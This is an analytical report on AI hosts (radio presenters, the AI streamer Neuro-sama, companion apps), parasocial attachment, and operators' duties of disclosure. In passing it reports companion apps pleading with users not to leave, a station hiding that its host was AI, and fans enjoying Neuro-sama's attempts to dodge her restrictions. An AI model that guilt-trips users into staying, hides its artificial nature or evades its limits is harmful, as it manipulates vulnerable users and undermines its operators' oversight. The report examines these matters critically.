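# AI hosts, parasocial attachment and the duties of those who run them

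## What parasocial attachment is and how an AI host changes it

An AI host is an AI system that appears before an audience, or a single user, as a persona whose name, voice and manner stay much the same from day to day. Part of its appeal is the relationship that the audience feels with it. AI hosts now present radio shows, play video games for live viewers, sell goods in shopping streams and keep people company in private chats. Each has an operator, the company or person who runs the host and earns from it. A persona cannot sign a contract or pay a fine, so any duties to the audience fall on the operator.

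AI hosts reach people in three formats. In a broadcast, such as a radio show, one host speaks to many people who cannot answer. In a live, interactive format, the host still speaks to many people, but viewers type messages and the host answers some of them aloud. Neuro-sama, an AI streamer whose fans know the character is artificial, works this way, and so do many sales hosts. In private conversation, the host talks with one person and replies to every message. Companion apps use this format, and some respond to a user's goodbye with a plea to stay.

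### A bond with someone who does not know you

Listeners felt that they knew the voices on the radio long before any of those voices were synthetic. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" for this feeling in a 1956 essay in *Psychiatry*. They based the essay on observation of radio and television personalities and ran no experiments, according to AURA Lab's reference entry *parasocial interaction*. They were struck by how hard these performers worked to seem close, by speaking in a chatty tone, looking into the lens and leaving room for the audience to answer. They call this intimacy an illusion because reciprocity between performer and viewer "can only be suggested", in a passage quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*.

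Horton and Wohl described parasocial interaction as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". One-sided means that the viewer knows a performer who does not know them. Non-dialectical means that nothing the viewer says alters what comes next. The performer decides what happens, and the viewer's only power is to switch off. Years of watching may bring the viewer to feel closer, but the two never adjust to each other, which Horton and Wohl called "growth without development".

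AURA Lab gives the example of a long-time viewer of a nightly news anchor. The viewer talks back to the screen, misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation, trusts the anchor's account of events over a stranger's, and may grieve when the anchor retires. That trust is worth money to an advertiser, and the grief is real even though the anchor never knew the viewer existed.

Researchers now distinguish parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching or listening to a programme, of being in a two-way exchange with a performer who does not know you. A parasocial relationship is the one-sided bond that persists between encounters. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reports that scholars mostly treated the two as the same thing in the 1980s.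 It reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020, of which about 70% looked at relationships and 35% at interactions, with some covering both.

Researchers usually measure parasocial responses with a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with a series of statements. For a 2008 study of German Formula 1 fans, Tilo Hartmann and two colleagues wrote statements about the lasting bond, including "I think my favorite racing driver is like an old friend" and one about missing the driver after a long absence from television. The Experience of Parasocial Interaction scale, which Hartmann published with Charlotte Goldhoorn in 2011, measures the passing feeling that performer and viewer are aware of, attend to and adjust to each other. The last of its six statements is "I had the feeling that ... X reacted to what I said or did". Hartmann reports in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*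 that respondents usually agree with this statement least.

The main difficulty in applying the old scales to AI is that a chatbot user who agrees with that statement is correct, whereas a television viewer who agrees with it is mistaken.

The most popular scale, from 1985, appeared in 86 of the studies that Schramm and colleagues reviewed, but it does not properly separate parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships. Surveys outnumbered experiments by more than two to one, so much of the literature cannot establish cause and effect. Only 3% of the studies dealt with radio, music or podcasts, and very few sampled mainly adolescents (3.2%) or older adults (1.2%). The studies therefore offer little evidence about how AI radio presenters affect listeners, or how hosts of any kind affect adolescents.

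### Social responses to a known machine

Parasocial attachment matters for AI hosts because people respond socially even when they know that a machine is talking. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University showed this in the 1990s, in a series of experiments under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one of them, people worked through a session with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people soften a criticism when its target is in the room. When asked afterwards, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

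Nass attributed these responses to mindlessness. Words, turn-taking and a social role trigger habits that people learned with other people, even when they don't believe the machine is a person. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI Companionship Develops* that recent evidence suggests desktop computers have become too mundane to draw such responses. But a system that speaks fluently, remembers a birthday and answers to a name gives far stronger social cues than a text display did thirty years ago.

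People can also come to respond this way to a new machine quickly. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who used AI companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a generic bot. By the third week, participants' perceptions of the bot were converging on their perceptions of their own companions. How they saw their companions strongly predicted how they saw the bot, so much of the feeling may have carried over, and people who have never had a companion might well take longer.

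Telling people that a host is artificial matters for honesty, but it probably does not end their attachment, so the operator still has to decide how to respond to it.

### Whether "parasocial" is the right word

Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that put artificial intelligence alongside celebrities and fictional characters. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Jaime Banks (2026), of Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, calls this a false equivalence. Banks argues that the term is wrong for every human interaction with conversational agents, such as voice assistants, AI companions and some social robots.

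Banks argues that reciprocity, at its core, consists of exchanges in which each side's conduct depends on the other's. That core does not include intention, humanity or equality. Conversational agents plainly qualify, and many cannot avoid it because they are designed to answer whatever the user says. Banks then compares these agents with Horton and Wohl's description. The exchange is not one-sided, because each turn builds on the one before, and the machine does not control it alone. Nor is it imaginary, because the messages and the association exist even though one participant is artificial. Many agents adapt to their users over time, which is a kind of mutual development. Many users also put in effort and feel responsible for the agent's survival, whereas Horton and Wohl's viewer owed the performer nothing.

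Banks anticipates three objections. The first is that the relationship is too unequal, because a machine that cannot refuse to reply is not a partner. She answers that children and parents are also unequal, and often unable to leave, yet nobody calls their bond parasocial. The second is that the relationship is a fiction, because users mistake an engineered simulation for a being with thoughts and feelings. Banks cites research in which users know they are dealing with a machine and take account of it, for instance by treating glitches as part of its personality. She adds that nobody has certain access to any other mind. The third is that the human projects the affection onto the machine, even if messages flow both ways. She replies that people also read inner lives into their dogs, and that if projection were the test, nearly every relationship would be parasocial.

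She also thinks the error is harmful, because researchers who assume a one-sided bond will measure the wrong things, and because outside research the word implies that an experience people value is unreal.

Parasocial scholarship supports her main point. Hartmann had already argued in 2023 that talking to a chatbot is not parasocial, because a lack of reciprocity defines parasocial interaction and because other fields already study why people see minds in machines.

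Banks seems to be right about the conversation itself. But her definition of reciprocity is thin, as she admits, and an automated telephone menu comes close to meeting it. People usually want a friend to have a stake in how they fare, and replies that depend on their last message do not show such a stake. The comparison with dogs has a similar gap. An owner who believes their dog is fond of them is making a fair guess, because the dog's nervous system resembles their own. A language model that has learned from human writing would produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything, so the sentences are poor evidence either way. Some of the research on users who know what they are dealing with comes from a Reddit community about AI partners, whose members have presumably thought about the question more than most. A person can also know that a companion is a machine without knowing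 what its operator has tuned it to do.

The larger omission is the operator, since Banks describes only a human and a machine. In Horton and Wohl's studio, the performer controlled the exchange and was visible on screen. In a companion app, the user and the system shape the conversation together, but a company that takes no visible part in it sets the persona's temperament, memory and price, and can rewrite or delete the persona overnight. The company therefore holds much of the control that Horton and Wohl attributed to the performer, and exercises it by setting the terms of the conversation. A reciprocal relationship can still be harmful. Parents and children have a reciprocal relationship, and parents carry heavy duties because the child cannot bargain or walk away. If relationships with AI companions are as real as Banks says, that is a reason to expect more of a companion's operator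 than of a television station.

### Where the word fits

The dispute shrinks when the formats are considered separately. "Parasocial" fits a broadcast host best, because a synthetic presenter that reads links to a whole city has no information about any listener, and no listener can change what it says next. But a listener who grows fond of an AI presenter has a one-sided bond with something that isn't a person, whereas the news anchor was a person who might have answered a letter.

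Livestreams are partly parasocial. Daniel and Kowert (2021) call the bond on the streaming site Twitch "one-and-a-half" sided. Hartmann explains that the bond isn't fully two-sided because most viewers never write to the streamer, and the streamer can answer only a few of those who do. A viewer who gets an answer has had a real two-way exchange. The others can still come away feeling that they had one, that the streamer spoke to them personally, or that the streamer shares the closeness they feel.

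Hartmann describes a Twitch experiment by Tim Wulf and colleagues in which a streamer posted a thank-you message that either named the individual viewer or addressed everyone at once, while a control group got no message. Viewers who were named felt most involved in an exchange, and the streamer had in fact addressed them personally. But viewers who saw only the collective thanks also felt more involved than the control group, as did people who watched the streamer reply to others. Hartmann traces the imbalance to the limits of human performers, who must divide their attention and affection among thousands. An AI streamer does not get tired, but it can speak only one reply at a time to a crowded chat, so most of its viewers are also watching it reply to someone else.

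In private conversation, replies are no longer scarce, because the operator can run a separate exchange for every user and answer every message. The imbalance of knowledge also reverses. Hartmann observes that a follower normally knows far more about a performer than the performer knows about the follower. Users of AI agents, however, disclose a great deal about themselves, including things they would not tell another person, according to research reviewed by Hwang and colleagues. Those disclosures pass through the operator's system, and few users know nearly as much about the operator.

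Evidence from China points the same way. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) collected 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments about AI romance from the social platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom were in relationships with an AI. They compared AI partners with human partners and with characters in romantic video games, and concluded that AI romance extends parasocial romance and is reciprocal, because user and system continually influence each other. The 12 are a small sample, and they had chosen this kind of romance. The comparison is still useful, because a video-game suitor is much closer to the figures that Horton and Wohl's word "parasocial" described well.

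From here on, this report uses "parasocial" for an audience's connection to a broadcast host, and for a stream viewer's connection to a host who does not answer them. It calls a user's connection to a companion app a "relationship", not a parasocial one, without implying that the system feels anything. Where researchers have given companion users a parasocial scale, as Hwang and colleagues did, the report keeps their label. "Attachment" applies to all three formats and means an emotional bond that makes a person seek closeness to the host and feel distress at losing it. "Emotional dependence" is more worrying. It means relying on a host for comfort in a way that the person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other sources of support.

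### Four questions

The same questions apply to every host, whatever its format.

1. **Does the audience know that the host is artificial?** A companion's user nearly always does. A radio listener may have no way to tell.

2. **How does the operator use the attachment?** Some attachment comes with any good host. An operator can leave it alone, or can design for it and then lean on it when a user tries to log off or stop paying.

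3. **Who pays for what the host says?** People who trust a host also trust its recommendations. "Disclosure" can mean telling the audience that a host is artificial or telling it that a message is paid advertising, and an operator may do the one and neglect the other.

4. **What happens when the host ends?** The close of the soap opera *Neighbours* left enough grief among its fans to be the subject of a study, *When TV neighbours become good friends*. A soap opera at least ends for everybody at once. An operator can change or withdraw a companion for a single user, on any day it likes.

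## A radio host whom listeners were not told was artificial

By April 2025 the Sydney hip-hop station CADA had been broadcasting *Workdays with Thy* for about six months. The show ran for four hours every weekday from 11am, and its host was an AI whose voice was cloned from an office worker's. The station's owner, the Australian Radio Network (ARN), had not told listeners that the host was artificial. At least 72,000 people heard the show in its last month of ratings, according to ARY News' *Australian Radio Network Faces Backlash Over AI-generated host* (2025).

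ARN gave those listeners good reason to picture a person. The show's web page carried a photograph of a young woman and invited people to hear new songs "first with Thy". On air, though, Thy said very little. Stephanie Coombes, a journalist who publishes a newsletter about audio, tuned in one Friday and never heard the host speak. In The Carpet's *Meet Thy*, she writes that the closest thing to a host in archived shows was a rather mechanical female voice, which named the coming songs just before the hour but never gave its own name.

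Coombes had started with a tip-off. She noticed that Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts, and that nobody had announced the hiring, which is unusual in radio. She then isolated the voice from two consecutive days, when it had introduced songs by Beyoncé and David Guetta as "old school", and found that the phrase sounded identical both times. In her article, she did not claim to be certain that Thy was artificial. Sam Buckingham-Jones of the *Australian Financial Review* then got the story confirmed, as Coombes recounts in The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*.

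The voice came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning. ElevenLabs wrote that an ARN employee who works in finance had agreed to the use of her voice, and that the synthetic version was live within an hour of ARN uploading the samples. It is less clear who wrote the words. Coombes wrote that a person had to type out every sentence and load the audio files into the station's playback system, but the trade site radioinfo reported that AI generated the content as well as the voice.

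ARN described the show as a trial of AI audio tools. In a statement quoted in *'Tokenistic and backwards'* (Lee, 2025), the network said the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring" to radio. It did not explain why it hadn't told listeners that Thy was artificial. Fayed Tohme, who led the project, had written in a LinkedIn post, which he later deleted, that Thy "sounds real" and had fans. A week later, Lee reported in *ARN's AI voice creator speaks out on 'presenter' Thy* (2025) that ARN still had not said whether it paid the employee.

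ARN broke no broadcasting rule. According to The Independent, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates radio, said at the time that it had no rules against AI in broadcast content. The closest thing to an obligation was in ElevenLabs' usage policy, which requires organisations that run AI agents to tell users clearly that they are interacting with AI, though listening to a song announcement probably doesn't count as interacting.

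Nobody seems to have surveyed CADA's listeners afterwards. The loudest critics were journalists and voice actors, and part of their anger was about representation. By Coombes's count, Thy was the only visibly non-white host across nine ARN stations. The ratings don't show how listeners reacted to the news either. CADA had its second-best Sydney result ever, with 14,000 extra listeners, but WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) points out that the measurement period ended before the story broke. At most, the figures suggest that the show did not drive people away while they thought the host was human, and many of them presumably came for the music.

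### Presenters whose artificiality was public

Six months before the Thy story, a Polish public station had openly used AI presenters. OFF Radio Kraków relaunched in October 2024 with what it called the country's first experiment in which the journalists "are virtual characters created by AI", according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*. The three presenters, all supposedly in their early twenties, each had a two-hour weekly music show. Human journalists wrote the material and AI voiced it. Over 23,000 people signed a petition against the presenters, The Decoder's *Polish radio station ends AI presenter test after public backlash* reports. The station had planned to run the experiment for up to three months but stopped after a week.

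The public objected to what the station had done rather than to its honesty about it. The station had let its human presenters go a few weeks earlier, and one of them, Mateusz Demski, started the petition. It had also broadcast a conversation between its AI hosts and an imitation of the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died 12 years before, and Polskie Radio traces the controversy to that programme. People could object in the first week because the station had announced what it was doing, whereas CADA's listeners could not object for half a year. That delay is a real commercial advantage of concealment, and a good reason not to leave the choice to disclose to operators.

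Marcin Pulit, the station's editor-in-chief, said in a statement that staff "were surprised by the level of emotion that accompanied this experiment", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024).

Other broadcasters have briefly concealed that a presenter was AI so that they could reveal it later. On 20 October 2025, Channel 4's British television programme *Dispatches* showed a documentary about AI and jobs whose presenter appeared to report from several locations. In the closing moments, the presenter told viewers, "I'm not real." Channel 4 called this a deliberate stunt to show how convincing the technology had become. According to Advanced Television, the channel also said that the film met its disclosure guidelines because the reveal left viewers informed. There is little evidence of how viewers reacted.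 TechRadar's *Channel 4 makes history with Britain's first AI TV presenter* quotes one viewer who enjoyed the twist and likened it to the series *Black Mirror*, but its own writer thought the admission came too late.

The Swiss public radio station Couleur 3 ran a similar experiment in April 2023, this time with clones of its own hosts. The clones went on air at 6am with scripts that AI had written and staff had checked, and the station told its audience at noon. Some listeners were impressed and others asked for the humans back. Antoine Multone, who runs the station, said in Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* that the audience's main message was that they wanted a companion and wanted it to be human. This delighted Multone, so he may have remembered it more readily than the compliments, but it is close to what research on parasocial bonds would predict.

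Both broadcasters misled people for a few hours at most, then told them so in the same medium. But anyone who switched off *Dispatches* early, or who heard Couleur 3 only over breakfast, may have missed the announcement.

### What listeners notice and what they mind

Synthetic voices are now so good that listeners can hardly rely on their ears to detect them. Radio Ink's *Study* and Radio Online's *Study* describe the design of a test that Crowd React Media, an American research firm, ran in May and June 2026 with 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. The researchers recorded two scripts, a station promotion for a gas card giveaway and a Mother's Day reminder, each with a professional voice actor and with an AI voice. Half the participants heard the human version and half heard the AI version, without knowing which. The two versions scored almost identically on trust, energy and likability.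 Perceptions shifted significantly once listeners learned that a voice was AI, although more than half said they were fine with a station using AI.

These were short voiceovers, and the human benchmark was a single actor. A voice that passes as human in a promotion for a gas card might not pass over four hours of chat, where a host has to be funny, react to the news and remember what happened yesterday. But the finding applies fairly well to Thy, because Thy did little more than read short announcements. It also fits a 2025 laboratory result, Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*, in which voice clones could sound as real to participants as human recordings.

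The change in listeners' feelings after they learned the host was artificial is more interesting than their earlier attachment. The audio had not changed, so they were reacting to a fact about its source. People who say that only the sound matters have to explain why that fact affected listeners.

In a second survey, which dealt with hosts directly, Edison Research found that 66% of weekly podcast consumers in the United States would feel deceived, upset, sceptical or betrayed if a favourite host became AI (Cameron Coats, 2026, *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap*). The figure combines four reactions, and scepticism is much milder than betrayal. The question was also about losing a favourite, so some of those people may have been reacting more to losing the human than to the AI. Couleur 3's clones are closer to that situation than Thy is, since few people can have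 had Thy as a favourite before it was artificial.

People's answers to hypothetical questions predict their behaviour poorly. In May 2026, for example, Edison surveyed 1,005 fiction listeners for a company that makes audiobooks with AI. The share willing to try AI narration rose from 31% to 65% after they heard samples, according to Brad Hill of the trade site RAIN News. In the blind part of the study, 61% of those who heard AI narration took it for human. The client had an interest in these results, but it is quite believable that people dislike the idea of a synthetic voice more than the experience of one. Many of the 66% might keep listening to an AI host and stop thinking about it within a month.

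The Edison question does measure what people currently expect of a host. Two-thirds of a similar audience said they would mind, which is evidence against an operator's claim that its listeners wouldn't. The audiobook result doesn't support that claim either, because those listeners were asked whether they would choose AI narration, and CADA never offered its listeners a choice.

### Whether concealment wrongs a listener who cannot tell

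If a CADA listener enjoyed the show and never suspected or learned that the host was artificial, it isn't obvious what that person lost. The songs were the same, and the announcements were accurate.

Listeners' inability to hear the difference is a weak defence, however. A restaurant that serves horse as beef cheats its diners even if none of them can taste the difference. Diners rely on the menu because they cannot check the meat themselves, and listeners rely on a station in the same way. ARN put a name and a photograph on its website alongside those of its human presenters, which led people to believe something false about who was speaking to them. Some listeners will hardly have known they held this belief, but it was still false, and ARN could have corrected it in one sentence.

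Listeners who don't know that a host is artificial also cannot decide how attached to become. Parasocial relationships build over months of hearing the same voice. Some people would willingly grow fond of an AI host, as the fans of Neuro-sama have done knowingly. Others, apparently including Couleur 3's listeners, would prefer to become attached only to a person. They need to know early on, so an announcement after six months comes too late for them. This seems to be the strongest objection to hiding an AI host, and it applies to a lasting persona rather than a one-off voiceover. The concealment probably did limited damage at CADA, because a voice that names a few songs each hour gives people little to grow fond of. Concealment would be far worse with a talkative breakfast host that told invented stories about its weekend.

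Concealment can also harm people who never heard the show. Once listeners learn that one station hid an AI host, they have some reason to wonder about the others, and an honest human presenter can't easily prove on air that they are human. Coombes complained that audiences would end up debating whether their hosts exist. No one has measured such a loss of trust after the Thy story, but broadcasters may be taking the risk seriously. Radio World's *Time for Your "AI or Human?" Radio Announcement Quiz* mentions that iHeartMedia, a large American radio company, has adopted a "guaranteed human" pledge. The company probably wouldn't promise this if it thought listeners took it for granted.

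The best defence of ARN is that radio personas were never entirely real. Presenters use stage names, read jokes that other people wrote and put on a cheerful voice for early shows. Some record their links days ahead, or speak to a city they have never visited as if they lived there. A 2023 survey of more than 2,500 Americans by the research firm NuVoodoo listed AI hosts that simulate humans alongside hosts who pretend to be live or local (Media Confidential, 2024). On this view, Thy was another studio trick, and a fairly mild one, since a real woman had lent her voice.

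This argument has some merit. If it is wrong to hide an AI host, it is probably also somewhat wrong to fake a local one, and the industry's habit of doing so is no excuse. But most listeners know roughly how much performance to expect from a presenter, and in 2024 they had no reason to suspect that the presenter might not exist. A human host with a stage name also decides what to say, or at least agrees to say it. Teresa Lim of the Australian Association of Voice Actors made this point about the finance worker. ARN could have used the worker's cloned voice to say anything, and the worker could not walk out of the studio as a real host can.

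The reply would be stronger if listeners assumed that daytime music hosts were synthetic unless told otherwise, because a station that said nothing would then mislead hardly anyone. Radio listeners did not assume this in 2025, and the Edison figure suggests that podcast listeners don't assume it about their hosts now.

### Disclosure that reaches someone who tunes in halfway

Australia's revised code for commercial radio, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires AI disclosure. ACMA described it in *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) as the first broadcasting code in the country to address AI. Commercial Radio & Audio, the industry's trade body, writes the code and ACMA registers it. AI was not among the changes or questions in the trade body's 2025 consultation, *Code Review*, which closed a few weeks after the Thy story broke, so the drafters evidently added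 the provision later.

Clause 11 of Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026) covers news and any programme that goes out at least once a month, if a synthetic AI voice hosts it. The station must provide "appropriate transparency", and it can do so in any one of several ways:

- during the episode, or during a later one
- on a website or social media channel
- in any other way that the station considers appropriate

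ARN could therefore have complied by adding a line to Thy's web page. James Cridland complains in *New Australian broadcast rules* that a station could bury the notice where nobody looks. Simon Kennedy, president of the voice actors' association, told Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that the rule was "not close to good enough", partly because it leaves out advertisements, weather and traffic. Clause 11 also doesn't cover a human reading lines that AI wrote, though it would cover the Kraków presenters, which were AI voices reading lines that humans wrote. The European Union's transparency duty for AI systems is not confined to radio.

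Elsewhere the same code is much stricter about timing. A reasonable listener must be able to recognise an advertisement as advertising "at the time of the broadcast". A station that airs a feature with an explicit sexual theme must give a warning beforehand and repeat it every hour. The options in clause 11 look more like the code's rule for news corrections, which can also appear in a later episode or online. ACMA (2025) had already criticised that rule because a correction on a website may never reach the people who heard the mistake. The objection applies at least as well to disclosures about an AI host. The advertising rule is the better model, since listeners need to know during the broadcast that the host is artificial.

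Disclosure is harder in audio than on a screen. A caption can stay in the corner of a video for as long as the presenter is visible, but a spoken sentence lasts only a few seconds. Apple Podcasts asks for disclosure in both the audio and the episode notes, according to Cridland. That works reasonably well for a recording that most people play from the start, but live radio listeners tune in at different times. If CADA had made an announcement at 11am, somebody who got into the car at 12.40 every day would never have heard it.

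An hourly notice would tell most regular listeners that the host is artificial within a week or two, well before much attachment could form. Someone who listens for 20 minutes at a random time has a one-in-three chance of hearing the notice, and after five such sessions the chance is about 87%. This calculation assumes that people tune in at random times, which commuters don't. A driver who listens from 12.40 to 1pm each day would never hear a notice at ten past the hour, so the station has to vary when it airs. The code already requires stations to announce its existence every week in this way, at different times and in different programmes.

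Lim wanted a disclaimer every time the voice went on air. That would have been easy for a host like Thy, which spoke about once an hour. For a host that talks every few minutes, it would become tiresome, and listeners would probably stop noticing it. A less intrusive way is to make the disclosure part of the name, so that the host introduces itself as "Thy, CADA's AI host" whenever it would normally give its name. An hourly notice would cover hosts that rarely give their name. The wording should be that plain. "An experiment in new audio technology" would be accurate, but most people would not understand from it that the host is artificial.

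The code still covers broadcasts but not the same programme online, so a station that tells radio listeners its host is AI can leave the notice out for people who play the show through an app. ACMA cites figures showing that 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 listened to radio online in a given week in 2024, up from 15% in 2021. The regulator has asked stations to extend the safeguards voluntarily and expects new regulations if they refuse.

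## An AI streamer whose fans know she is artificial

Neuro-sama is an AI streamer, a cartoon girl who chats, sings and plays video games on Twitch and the Chinese platform Bilibili. A British programmer known as Vedal created and operates her. Much of the show is about her being artificial, so an hourly notice saying so would be pointless. Fans call the character "she", and many also enjoy discussing the software. They are a useful test case for what an operator still owes viewers who already know they are watching an AI.

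### How the show works

A large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, generates Neuro-sama's lines. Other software reads them aloud in a high-pitched voice, moves the avatar and puts captions on the screen. Vedal often appears as a turtle on the avatar's head. He bickers with Neuro-sama, sometimes mutes her and, in "developer streams", works on her code while the audience watches. A second AI character, Evil Neuro, is presented as her twin sister.

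Typing in the public chat is free, but a message is easy to miss. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 550,628 chat messages in 20.6 hours across eight ordinary streams, or more than seven a second. A viewer who badly wants an answer can pay to have a message highlighted. Viewers can also buy monthly channel subscriptions for themselves or for others.

In November 2025 Vedal's channel ranked eighth on Twitch's all-time list of channels by the most subscribers they have had at once. Its peak was then 167,017, according to Hu and Freeman's *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (2026). On 19 December 2025 Vedal began a "subathon", a marathon stream in which every gifted subscription adds time to a countdown clock. Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel* (2026) put the count at over 162,000 on 2 January, more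 than any human streamer had at the time. A week later it was above 328,900, and it peaked at 343,215. The channel was still third on the all-time list in October 2026, far behind the human streamer Kai Cenat, who once had 1.1 million.

The peaks exaggerate her regular following, since a subscription lasts only a month and viewers bought many as gifts during the subathon. But few human streamers have persuaded an audience to buy subscriptions on such a scale.

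### Affection for a character known to be software

VTubers, streamers who perform through an animated avatar, depend on deep parasocial bonds with their audiences, and there was reason to expect weaker bonds with an AI streamer. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (2025) raises the possibility that a manufactured persona could get in the way of such attachment.

Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 fans, whom they recruited mostly through fan groups and social media with a raffle for three Neuro-sama plush toys. More than half watched her streams or clips almost every day. Of these 334 fans, 99% liked her as a streamer, 98% said her streams made them feel relaxed and comfortable, and 94% felt happy when people praised her. Over half felt a little sad when she had technical trouble or when viewers tricked her.

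The survey also asked fans to tick every description that fitted their relationship with her:

| Description | Share of fans |
|---|---|
| A tech project by a talented developer | 72% |
| A virtual friend who provides companionship | 70% |
| An "electronic daughter" who needs care | 69% |
| A program to test and explore | 45% |

If 72% ticked "tech project" and 70% ticked "virtual friend", at least 42% ticked both. So a large group of fans see no contradiction between knowing Neuro-sama is a tech project and treating her as a friend.

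Ye and colleagues call this a "transparent parasocial relationship", in which fans project feelings onto a performer they know is not human. On this account, Neuro-sama's fans do not need to believe that she is a person, because they want consistency from her. Unlike a human VTuber, she has no performer behind the avatar who can get tired, slip out of character or quit. One of the 12 fans interviewed described her as "a complete role-play that never breaks character". Another reason raised in the interviews was that she won't suddenly "collapse" or disappear.

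The idea is convincing as an account of what fans feel, but it leaves a gap in describing their situation because, like Banks's account of AI companions, it includes little about the operator. Vedal chooses Neuro-sama's training data, sets her filters and decides when she appears, so her stability depends on him about as much as a human VTuber's depends on the performer.

Vedal also helps to shape the feelings that fans project. The channel presents Neuro-sama as a 14-year-old girl, according to *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, an Annenberg School for Communication article about a study that followed her streams and fan community for 15 months. Vedal often acts like a weary father on the show, so fans who talk about an electronic daughter are partly taking up a role the show offers them.

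Moments of sympathy seem to turn casual viewers into committed ones. When Ye and colleagues asked what had made people regular viewers, 19% pointed to special events, such as a birthday stream for Evil Neuro that many viewers thought Vedal had given fewer resources than her sister's. One fan said the controversy had made them "a firm member of the swarm", as fans call themselves. Another 19% mentioned conversations about the nature of AI, including ones in which Neuro-sama argued that her emotions were real. A fan said these conversations made her seem like more than "an AI to make money", an impression that benefits anyone who makes money from an AI.

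The survey did not ask whether fans had tried to watch less, spent more than they could afford or neglected their friends, so it provides little evidence about harm. Feeling relaxed during a stream is a mild form of attachment that people could also feel during a cookery programme. Ye and colleagues write that treating AI VTubers as people can lead to "deep emotional dependency" among fans. This may well happen to some, but the study's data show widespread fondness and do not measure dependence.

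### Paying to steer the performer

Of the fans surveyed, 42% had paid for something connected with Neuro-sama. Of those who had paid, 81% cited affection for her as a main reason and 77% cited support for Vedal. To study the role of payments during streams, Ye and colleagues compared logs from eight of her streams with logs from eight by Camila and six by Filian, two human VTubers with a similar chatty style. The logs covered between 20 and 24 hours for each streamer.

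| | Neuro-sama | The two human streamers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 and 12 |
| Share of chatters who sent a paid message | 1.59% | 1.18% and 0.83% |
| Paid messages that tried to steer the show | 85% | under half |
| Gini coefficient of income across streams | 0.24 | 0.35 and 0.41 |

Paid messages to a human streamer were usually reactions, such as wishing Filian luck before a tournament. Most paid messages to Neuro-sama were attempts to make something happen. When one viewer paid to ask what she remembered about them, she began a segment in which she asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them. Ye and colleagues conclude that Neuro-sama's fans pay to take part in the performance, whereas fans of a human streamer pay mainly for recognition.

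Another, less dramatic explanation is that fans probably want to steer Neuro-sama whether or not they pay, and payment moves them up the queue. Questions and commands were also the largest category of her free chat, at 26%. People ask chatbots questions, and a language model is often funniest when somebody gives it something to respond to, whereas a human host can fill an hour with stories from their own week. The operator still has something unusual to sell, since replies are scarce when seven messages arrive every second.

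The last row of the table concerns how evenly the money arrives. The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for inequality between people, here measures inequality between streams. It is 0 if every stream earns the same and approaches 1 if a single stream out of many earns everything. With n streams in order from the lowest-earning to the highest, and xᵢ as the income of the stream in position i, the formula is:

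G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ)

Suppose four streams earn $100, $200, $300 and $400. The formula gives them weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −300 − 200 + 300 + 1,200 = 1,000. The denominator is four times the total income, or 4,000, so the coefficient is 0.25, close to Neuro-sama's. If the same $1,000 arrives as $60, $140, $240 and $560, the coefficient rises to 0.40, close to the higher of the two human figures.

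Ye and colleagues infer that selling influence over an AI performer brings in steadier income than relying on a human's emotional high points. This inference is shaky, partly because Neuro-sama received about 105 paid messages per stream, against 46 for Filian and 35 for Camila, and a total made up of many small payments tends to vary less. The researchers also excluded special events to keep the comparison fair, but 68% of the payers in their survey said they paid mainly on special occasions. Her ordinary streams may bring in steady money while the largest sums arrive in bursts, as they did during the subathon.

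The comparison as a whole has other limits. In the survey, 42% of respondents had ever paid, while 1.59% of chatters paid during the logged streams. These figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the survey drew on devoted fans. The study covers only one AI streamer and 22 streams in all. Camila also regularly works with Neuro-sama, so their audiences probably overlap.

Language models also did most of the coding. One sorted the chat messages and agreed well with a human coder on a sample of 300. Another used the 30 seconds before and after each paid message to classify whether the sender was trying to steer the show. One of the researchers checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. A few of the models' classifications must be wrong, but hardly enough to produce the gap between 85% and less than half.

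### What viewers worry about

Hu and Freeman studied viewers' unprompted comments. They gathered more than 30,000 comments on 331 clips from a fan-run YouTube channel, posted between January 2023 and April 2025. They discarded comments of ten words or fewer and sampled 1,891 of the rest, taking equal numbers from the more-liked and less-liked halves under each video. These commenters, too, are probably keener than the average viewer, and the length filter removed many of the jokes.

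Most comments were appreciative. The largest group (29.25%) was about the personalities of Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro, how the two get along and how they seem to grow up. Another 18.51% expressed enjoyment of Neuro-sama's attempts to dodge her restrictions and her musings on her own existence, and 11.76% were about her relationship with Vedal. Viewers often saw technical faults as part of her personality, and one found it "kind of cute" when she lagged while processing donations.

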